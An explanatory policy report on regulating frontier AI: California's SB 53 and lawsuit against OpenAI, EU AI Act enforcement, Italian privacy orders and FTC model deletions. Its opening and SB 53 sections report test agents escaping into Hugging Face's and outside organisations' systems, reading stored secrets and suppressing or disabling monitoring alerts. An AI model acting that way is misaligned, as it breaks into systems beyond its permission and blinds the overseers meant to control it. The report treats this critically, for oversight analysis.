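OpenAI says that in July 2026 it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both made to refuse fewer cyber requests. Agents running on these models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. California alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, International Business Times UK reports in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

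The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. Several days after the first disclosure, neither company had given the attack's exact date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Also in July, Anthropic said that Claude models had left their test environments and entered three outside organisations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

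All of this happened during testing, so a government check on models just before release would have come too late. Officials would have had to look at how the companies ran their own tests.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Only California's law was in force in July, and the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet its reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under SB 53, a developer has to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

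- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

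There are no reports that the attack injured anyone or caused anything close to $1 billion in damage. The rule on deception comes closest to covering the attack, but the state would have needed evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this raised the risk of a catastrophe. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The deception rule might fit that case better than the attack.

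No public source shows whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed a report anyway. Outsiders can't use the state's public records law to get one, because SB 53 exempts incident reports. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year.

New York aligned some of its key definitions with California's, so its law might not have covered the attack either. If the attack had been covered, OpenAI would have had to report it by July 19 under a 72-hour rule and by July 31 in California, assuming the company learned of it on July 16.

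OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it opposed SB 1047 in 2024. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. But SB 53 doesn't require the department to review the definition of an incident, so the legislature may have to do so itself.

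### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

State authorities responded to the attack under older laws. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. He sued OpenAI on November 16.

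California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without enough control. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws on its first page, not SB 53. These laws let the state seek more than a fine, and Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

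He requests penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements.

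The state obtained the figure of 80 through an investigation, but it comes from OpenAI's own account and doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta says the company refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It also says it has strengthened its safeguards since July, though that work began before the lawsuit. No court has ruled on the allegations.

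Four advocacy groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists incidents including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public, but there has been at least one complaint that a company broke its own plan. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A company that writes its own plan can also dispute its meaning, and a court would have to settle the dispute.

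Bonta also alleges in his complaint that OpenAI failed to follow its "own internal policies". That resembles an SB 53 violation, but an internal policy is not necessarily part of the published framework.

### Independent audits in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Under the California and New York laws, officials may have to investigate a company themselves to check whether it is following its plan. An auditor could look at test records and find, for example, that a company had promised constant monitoring but often left agents unwatched.

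The auditor will check only whether the company met its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A weak plan could therefore pass. The auditor also has a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays it, and the external auditors promised under the White House accord might have the same problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, which would address the conflict of interest but wouldn't stop weak plans from passing.

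### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress can do this, and so can a federal agency if Congress has given it the power, but a president can't do it by executive order. Congress rejected a ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only days later, as the National Law Review noted.

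California opposed the Federal Communications Commission's inquiry into pre-empting state AI laws. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* reports that 36 state attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress to keep pre-emption out of the annual defence bill.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them essentially a national framework. A developer could probably use one safety plan in all three states and report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Supporters of pre-emption worry that companies will face a different law in every state, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,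 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", but this argument is fairly weak for these three laws.

SB 53 also allows California to let developers follow federal reporting rules instead of its own, if the federal rules are at least as strict. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed federal legislation in September 2026, but Congress has not passed a law that would replace the state ones. No court appears to have blocked any of the three state laws.

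### Whether companies should write the standard

Critics have good reason to worry about companies setting their own standards, because SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their promises, so a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. Public criticism may discourage very weak plans, but only if outsiders can recognise them from the published versions.

The best argument for this approach is that regulators don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) argues that companies have much of the relevant expertise and should design the safeguards, while government checks their claims and gathers evidence for later laws. Detailed rules could also go out of date quickly, as some of UK AISI's cyber tests did.

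However, SB 53 does not give the state power to test models or inspect companies' test environments, so officials depend largely on what developers and whistleblowers tell them. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

Officials can require a report when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems even if they don't know how to contain the agent, so their lack of expertise is a poor reason for the narrow definition of an incident. The legislature could add such intrusions to the list of reportable incidents without telling developers how to run their tests. The state would then need enough staff to sort through the reports, since OpenAI alone has admitted to more than 80 losses of control.

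## The European Union's first demands to model developers

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can test AI models, which California's officials cannot do. Under the AI Act, it can also demand documents, require changes to a model and, as a last resort, make the developer withdraw it from the European market. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises model developers, gained these powers on August 2, 2026. So far it has publicly used only the power to request information.

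### What the Act requires

The Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. It also covers companies outside Europe if they offer the model there. EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025) explains that the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language. SB 53's threshold is a thousand times higher, so the EU rules cover many smaller models.

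Every provider must:

- keep technical documentation about the model and its development, which the AI Office can ask to see
- tell companies that build the model into their products what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the material it used for training

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", its term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as through cyberattacks or biological weapons. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By ChinaTalk's figures, the largest Chinese models have passed that level, so these duties could apply to models that are too small for SB 53 to cover.

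The provider of such a model must notify the Commission as soon as it knows it is developing one, but doesn't need the Commission's approval to release it. The provider must test the model, including by deliberately looking for weaknesses, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and cyberattack.

Arab48 reports that developers of open models can skip some of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but that they must still meet the copyright and training-summary requirements.

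These duties have applied since August 2, 2025 to models released on or after that date. The law firm WSGR notes that older models generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, so a company's newer models may be covered before its older ones.

The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the Act, did not change this timetable. But it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems built into certain regulated products. The amendment, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as reasons for the delay.

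The amendment also gave the AI Office oversight of most AI products that run on their maker's own model, as ChatGPT does. When it investigates those products, the office can enter a company's European premises, copy records and question staff. Its powers over the models themselves don't include such inspections.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

A company can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that it meets its duties. Independent experts drafted the code, which the EU published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for models with systemic risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's AI business signed only the safety and security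 chapter, and Meta has not signed.

Meta has the same legal duties as the others and must find another way to show that it complies. A signatory can still break the law, for example by failing to report a serious incident.

Signing the code affects how officials treat a company. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more requests and more detailed questions (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

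A developer can't reduce its legal risk under the EU rules by promising less, as it can under SB 53, because it has to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever it has promised. The duties are broad, though, so officials and developers may disagree about how much testing is enough.

### From informal talks to withdrawal

| Step | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
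| Dialogue | Discuss compliance with a developer | Regular since 2025 |
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | More than 30 companies |
| Article 92 | Test a model | None |
| Article 93 | Require changes, or have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| Article 101 | Fine the developer | None |

Informal talks are the AI Office's "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If they aren't enough, the office can use formal powers, usually starting with a request for information.

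If the answers are insufficient, the office can test the model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Testers can ask for the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model and any access the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the testers were doing. American and British testers get only what a developer agrees to give them.

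The Commission can appoint outside experts to run a test, but it must first consider their ties to AI companies, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. Because the Commission chooses these experts, they have less reason to please the developer than an auditor the developer hires.

The next step is to require changes, but the wording of the European Commission's *Article 93* makes this harder for safety than for paperwork. The Commission can directly require a provider to meet its documentation and copyright duties, but the clause that allows this does not mention the extra duties for models with systemic risk. It can require safety measures only after a test has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. If it wanted OpenAI to contain its test agents better, for example, it would apparently have to test a model first or persuade the company to offer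 a commitment, which it could then make binding.

The article doesn't require a test before the Commission asks a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model; the measure only has to be "necessary and appropriate". In an emergency, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market if there is initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. This could have much the same effect in Europe as the American export order on Fable 5, but the Commission would have to identify an apparent breach.

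### Whether a "simple" request needs an answer

The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. The title is confusing because the Digital Omnibus also uses the term "simple request", for a request that a company may decline to answer.

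That option applies to requests about AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. Requests about models come under the European Commission's *Article 91*, which has no voluntary category. The provider "shall supply the information requested", so a model developer has to answer regardless of the letter's title.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and that the company risks a fine if it doesn't answer the second. Article 91 doesn't mention a second request.

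### How large a fine could be

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for fining a provider that acts intentionally or negligently:

- It breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models.
- It fails to comply with a request for information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
- It fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested.
- It doesn't give the Commission access to a model for testing.

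The maximum for each of the four is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
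| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion | 3% |

The bottom row is close to the case of Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose maximum fine Christoph puts at more than €9 billion. A small developer could be fined a much larger share of its turnover, although the AI Act requires fines to be proportionate. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

The limit depends on turnover in the year before the decision, so it rises the longer a fast-growing company's case takes. If turnover doubles in a year, a one-year delay doubles the limit.

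Before fining a company, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must normally act within five years of the conduct. A request for information restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

### The requests of August 2026

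Sources disagree about when the AI Office sent its first requests. Mätzler gives August 24, while a law-firm analysis on Mondaq gives August 29. The later date can't be right, because Euractiv reported on August 26 that the requests had gone out that week, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them the same day. August 24 fits both reports. The August 29 date may come from a LinkedIn post published that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology.

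The Commission confirmed on September 1 that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission did not name them, but Borak reports that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Arab48 adds that some were Chinese.

Most of the letters seem to have been about copyright. Euractiv says more than 30 companies had to explain how they follow EU copyright rules. The Commission chose developers that had not answered its informal questions or had not published a summary of their training data. These summaries help authors and other rights holders find out whether a developer may have used their work.

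The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission has not said how many, and Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had left out some companies because it was already in close contact with them. The questions covered:

- how the company stops people or AI systems from stealing the model
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators
- what it does with safety recommendations from outside the company
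- how it monitors the model's use after release

A developer's answers could reveal gaps that a test of the finished model would miss, such as weak protection of the weights. But officials would need documents or a test to check the answers, because they are the company's own account.

### Questions about the July intrusions

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only recipients the Commission is known to have identified. The news agency dpa-AFX reported on October 9, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after the intrusions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient.

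In November, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that companies had answered the first round of requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on November 6 the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe.

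Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. California's law did not cover events of this kind. She added that the reports did not give a complete picture and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, in which case even an honest reply to the Commission could be incomplete.

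Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could start in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. By early December, the Commission had not announced an investigation, a model test or a fine, and no developer had publicly said that the requests had led it to change its models or procedures.

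*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the intrusions at all. The Act has exemptions for research, and OpenAI's agents ran partly on an unreleased model. Bloomberg's sources thought the intrusions could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Virkkunen argues that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

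Timing may also be a problem. The intrusions became public in July, before the Commission could fine anyone. The duties already applied to newer models, but a company could argue that the Commission can't punish earlier conduct with a power it gained later. That argument wouldn't protect a company that gave misleading answers in the autumn.

### Whether the AI Office can do the work

In July the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. The compliance team had about one person for each company that received a request in August. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, but the increase depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The Digital Omnibus includes a promise of "adequate resources" for the office but no amount.

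Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible, although the office already has to read replies to the copyright letters from many other companies.

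The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its lead scientific adviser. Complainants and whistleblowers can use online tools, and companies that build products on someone else's model can report the developer. These channels could give a small office information it would struggle to find alone.

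Testing is the least developed part. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has given few details. Even UK AISI spent five months on its newest cyber range, so the Commission may not be ready to run a comparable test soon. Until then, it could hire outside experts or work on a developer's machines.

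### Dialogue, delay and the burden on developers

The AI Office argues it should start with talks because they help developers improve how they assess and reduce risks. It says most developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code of Practice and are implementing it. Talks also suit a small office, since a company that expects a fine may send every answer through its lawyers.

The copyright letters show the limits of this approach. The duty to publish a training summary had applied to newer models for a year, yet dozens of companies had not published one or had ignored informal questions, so a formal demand was the obvious next step. Because the Commission has kept the companies' names secret, outsiders can't easily check whether they have since complied.

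The charge of slowness is less convincing for the first weeks, because the Commission had no formal powers over model developers until August 2 and sent its first requests about three weeks later. Those powers had not yet begun when the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained in July that Europe had met the Hugging Face attack with "silence". Christoph notes that under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Opening an investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic this winter would be similarly quick.

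Still, developers can release new models in the time an investigation takes. Relying on talks is also hardest to justify for incidents, because the Commission needs to know about every serious one and says it does not know about them all.

Developers object to the burden, and in April the technology trade association CCIA Europe (2026) asked the Commission for stronger rights of defence, better protection for models and more legal certainty in its draft procedures. Under the final rules, an accused company can't see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. Even then, only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the unredacted documents.

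Security is the most serious concern. If officials took a copy of a model's weights, thieves would have another place to steal them from, and switching off the developer's logs could make a theft harder to detect. The rules require outside experts to follow security protocols, and they allow an order to switch off logs only as far as needed to keep a test confidential and reliable. The Commission could reduce the risk further by testing the model on the developer's machines instead of taking a copy.

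An investigation could also strain relations with the United States. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a separate competition law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use its new AI powers anyway. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". The six months end on February 2, 2027.

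## Privacy and consumer law: Italy's orders against chatbots and model deletion in the United States

The European Commission has yet to test a model under the AI Act, but Italy's privacy regulator restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted that law. The regulator used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and does not mention AI models. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, to use personal data. It must also explain what it does with the data, keep it secure and report serious leaks. Companies outside Europe have the same duties if they offer services to people there.

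EU privacy law applies to chatbots because developers train models on internet text, which is full of information about real people, and because users type personal details into their conversations. A regulator can order a company to stop using such data, which may force it to switch the chatbot off. The regulator can also fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with 3% under the AI Act.

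### ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Press reports prompted Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an inquiry, according to Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On March 30 the Garante's president issued an emergency order telling OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The other members ratified the order on April 8, according to Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

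Besides the bug, the Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training the model on personal data, gave no proper notice to the people concerned and did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. The Garante gave the company 20 days to respond. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law.

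On April 11 the Garante set out conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, choose a valid legal basis for training, and let people object to that use or have false information about them corrected or erased. It also had to ask users their age and run an information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI had to meet most of these conditions by April 30, according to the Garante's *ChatGPT*.

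ChatGPT returned on April 28, 29 days after the order. OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and added a form that let people in the EU opt out of having their data used for training, as IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports. Users in Italy also had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's permission. This was the weakest of the changes, because a child could pass the check by clicking a button. The opt-out form mattered more, and it helped people across the EU even though only Italians had lost the service.

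### The fine and why a court annulled it

The Garante formally accused OpenAI of violations in January 2024 and announced a fine of €15 million on December 20, the date given by Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*. It found that OpenAI had:

- failed to report the March 2023 leak to the Garante
- trained its models without first identifying a legal basis
- given people inadequate information about the use of their data
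- launched ChatGPT without a way to check users' ages
- failed to run the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI appealed, arguing that the fine far exceeded its Italian revenue at the time, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026). In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

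Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026, without ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Colla considered only the first of the company's ten objections, that the Garante no longer had authority over the case.

That objection relied on the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule. When a company has its main or only EU office in one member state, that state's regulator normally leads on matters affecting several countries. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the 2023 emergency order, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised it on February 15, 2024. The Garante had started its penalty case less than three weeks earlier and did not decide it until November.

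The Garante argued it could still punish violations that had ended before February 15, and it had sent Ireland the files on those it considered continuing. Colla rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. According to the opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead regulator unless there is already a final decision. The opinion "mainly" concerned continuing violations, but Colla thought this word allowed the opinion to cover finished ones too. Colla also thought a regulator's authority should not depend on first settling how long a violation lasted.

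In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take over the allegations against OpenAI. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis of the ruling for the European Law Blog, disputes this. It argues that the regulator's authority depends on OpenAI's Irish office, so it may not cover conduct that ended before the office existed. If so, no regulator could punish OpenAI for how it launched ChatGPT.

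This gap may exist, but only a higher court or an Irish decision can show whether it does. No appeal by the Garante appears to have become public. The Garante has "temporarily" removed the fine decision from its website, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

The judgment does less to weaken the emergency power that led OpenAI to change ChatGPT. Colla noted that a national regulator can still take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, even if another country's regulator leads. The GDPR limits such measures to three months, but in 2023 OpenAI took only four weeks to meet most of the Garante's conditions.

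### Replika and Character.AI

Two months before its order against ChatGPT, the Garante had acted against a smaller chatbot, Replika, which simulates a friend or romantic partner. On February 2, 2023, it ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante thought the chatbot could harm children and emotionally fragile people, and found that Luka did not check users' ages and had no valid legal basis for using children's data.

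The Garante suspended that order in June 2023 on conditions that included age checks. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for the original violations, and announced the fine in May. It found that the age checks Luka added after the order still had flaws. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The company runs Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters. The Garante had opened its inquiry in November 2024. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* explains that the company offered the service in Italian from April 2024 but published its privacy notice only in English until August 2025. The notice was also so vague about training that readers could conclude the company was already using their conversations to improve its models,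 when it had not yet begun to do so in Europe.

Character had no EU office, so it could not use the argument on which OpenAI won its case. The sum is small for a company with a large international service, but the decision shows how detailed the Garante expects a developer's explanation of training to be.

### DeepSeek kept working in Italy

DeepSeek's chatbot app drew millions of downloads within days in January 2025. The Garante sent the Chinese company questions on January 28. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, was not subject to the GDPR, and had removed its app from Italian app stores.

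The Garante disagreed, and on January 30 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists grounds including an incomplete reply, a privacy policy available only in English, no clear legal basis for each use of data, data storage in China and no representative in the EU. Ignoring the order can bring a fine and criminal penalties.

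The order did not stop people in Italy from using DeepSeek. The Garante noted that the website was still available and that registered users could log in. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who had already downloaded the app could keep using it. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers but could not require them to block the site. Italian law lets officials order blocks for pirated football and illegal betting, but not for privacy violations.

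Italy's consumer and competition authority, AGCM, opened its own case in April 2025. The file, AGCM (2025), records that DeepSeek's web chat had been accessible from Italy since November 2023. When AGCM's officials tried the chatbot on December 10, 2025, more than ten months after the ban, it answered in Italian. This contradicts Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which describes DeepSeek as "effectively excluded" from Italy.

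AGCM got further with a narrower complaint. It objected that DeepSeek did not adequately warn users about "hallucinations", the false or invented statements that chatbots make. DeepSeek attended a hearing and offered to:

- show a permanent warning in Italian beneath the chat box and another on the registration page
- add a warning to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance
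- translate its terms of use into Italian
- reduce hallucinations through better training data, further training and access to current sources

AGCM made these promises binding on December 16, 2025, and closed the case without fining DeepSeek or finding that it had broken the law. The company had 90 days to carry out the promises. If it does not comply, it faces a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million, and AGCM can suspend its business for up to 30 days for repeated failures.

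The fourth promise concerns the model itself, which is rare in a consumer case, but it includes no target for the number of errors. The warnings are easier to check. AGCM said the Italian terms would be DeepSeek's first adaptation of its site for a single country. The company agreed to improve its service for Italians even though the Garante had forbidden it to use their data to run that service. It probably cooperated with AGCM because the changes were cheap and let it stay online, whereas complying with the Garante's order would have meant leaving Italy.

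### Ireland and the data used for training

Privacy law can also affect a model before its release. In June 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission persuaded Meta to pause plans to train models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts in Europe. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, easier ways to object, steps to remove identifying details from the data, and filters on the models' output.

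The commission took X to Ireland's High Court in August 2024 to stop it from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. Both cases changed what went into a model without a fine. The Irish regulator got these results partly because both companies had offices in Ireland and a large European business to protect.

### Deleting models in the United States

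The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which has banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices since 1938. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

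The FTC has required companies to delete both improperly obtained data and the models trained on them, because a company that deleted only the data could still profit from the model. Its settlements with a photo app, a weight-loss company and a pharmacy chain included this requirement.

| | Everalbum | WW International | Rite Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement announced | January 2021 | March 2022 | December 2023 |
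| Product | Ever, a photo storage app | Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children | Facial recognition in pharmacies |
| FTC's allegation | Misled users about facial recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Collected children's data without proper notice to parents or their consent | Wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves and lacked reasonable safeguards |
| Main legal basis | Deception under Section 5 | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | Unfairness under Section 5 |
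| Models to delete | Facial recognition models developed with users' photos | Models and algorithms developed with the children's data | Models and algorithms developed with shoppers' images |
| Fine | None | $1.5 million | None |

The Everalbum case shows most clearly why regulators order companies to delete models as well as data. The company had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to other businesses, so deleting only the photos would have let it keep the most valuable thing it had made from them.

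The FTC went further with Rite Aid because it objected to how badly the company's facial recognition system worked as well as to how the company handled data. Staff had followed or searched innocent shoppers, including an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid had to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and tell outside companies that had received the images to delete them and any models built from them.

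The FTC does not appear to have ordered the deletion of a large general model. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all had specialised systems and agreed to settle, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that resisted. OpenAI or Google would probably fight such an order because they would have much more to lose. The FTC began investigating OpenAI in 2023, partly over the same bug that caught the Garante's attention, but no order appears to have followed.

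Deletion would also be a much harsher penalty for a general model. A judge might hesitate to destroy a product that millions of people use because its developer had improperly obtained a small part of the training data. Retraining without that data could be very expensive, and nobody has a reliable way to remove its influence from a finished model of that size. Ordering a developer to delete an open-weight model would achieve little, because other people would still have copies.

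### The FTC's change of course

In September 2024, under President Biden, the FTC announced a group of cases against companies that made false claims about AI or used it to deceive people. Under President Trump, it has continued to bring cases about false claims, including a 2025 action against Workado over the claimed accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text.

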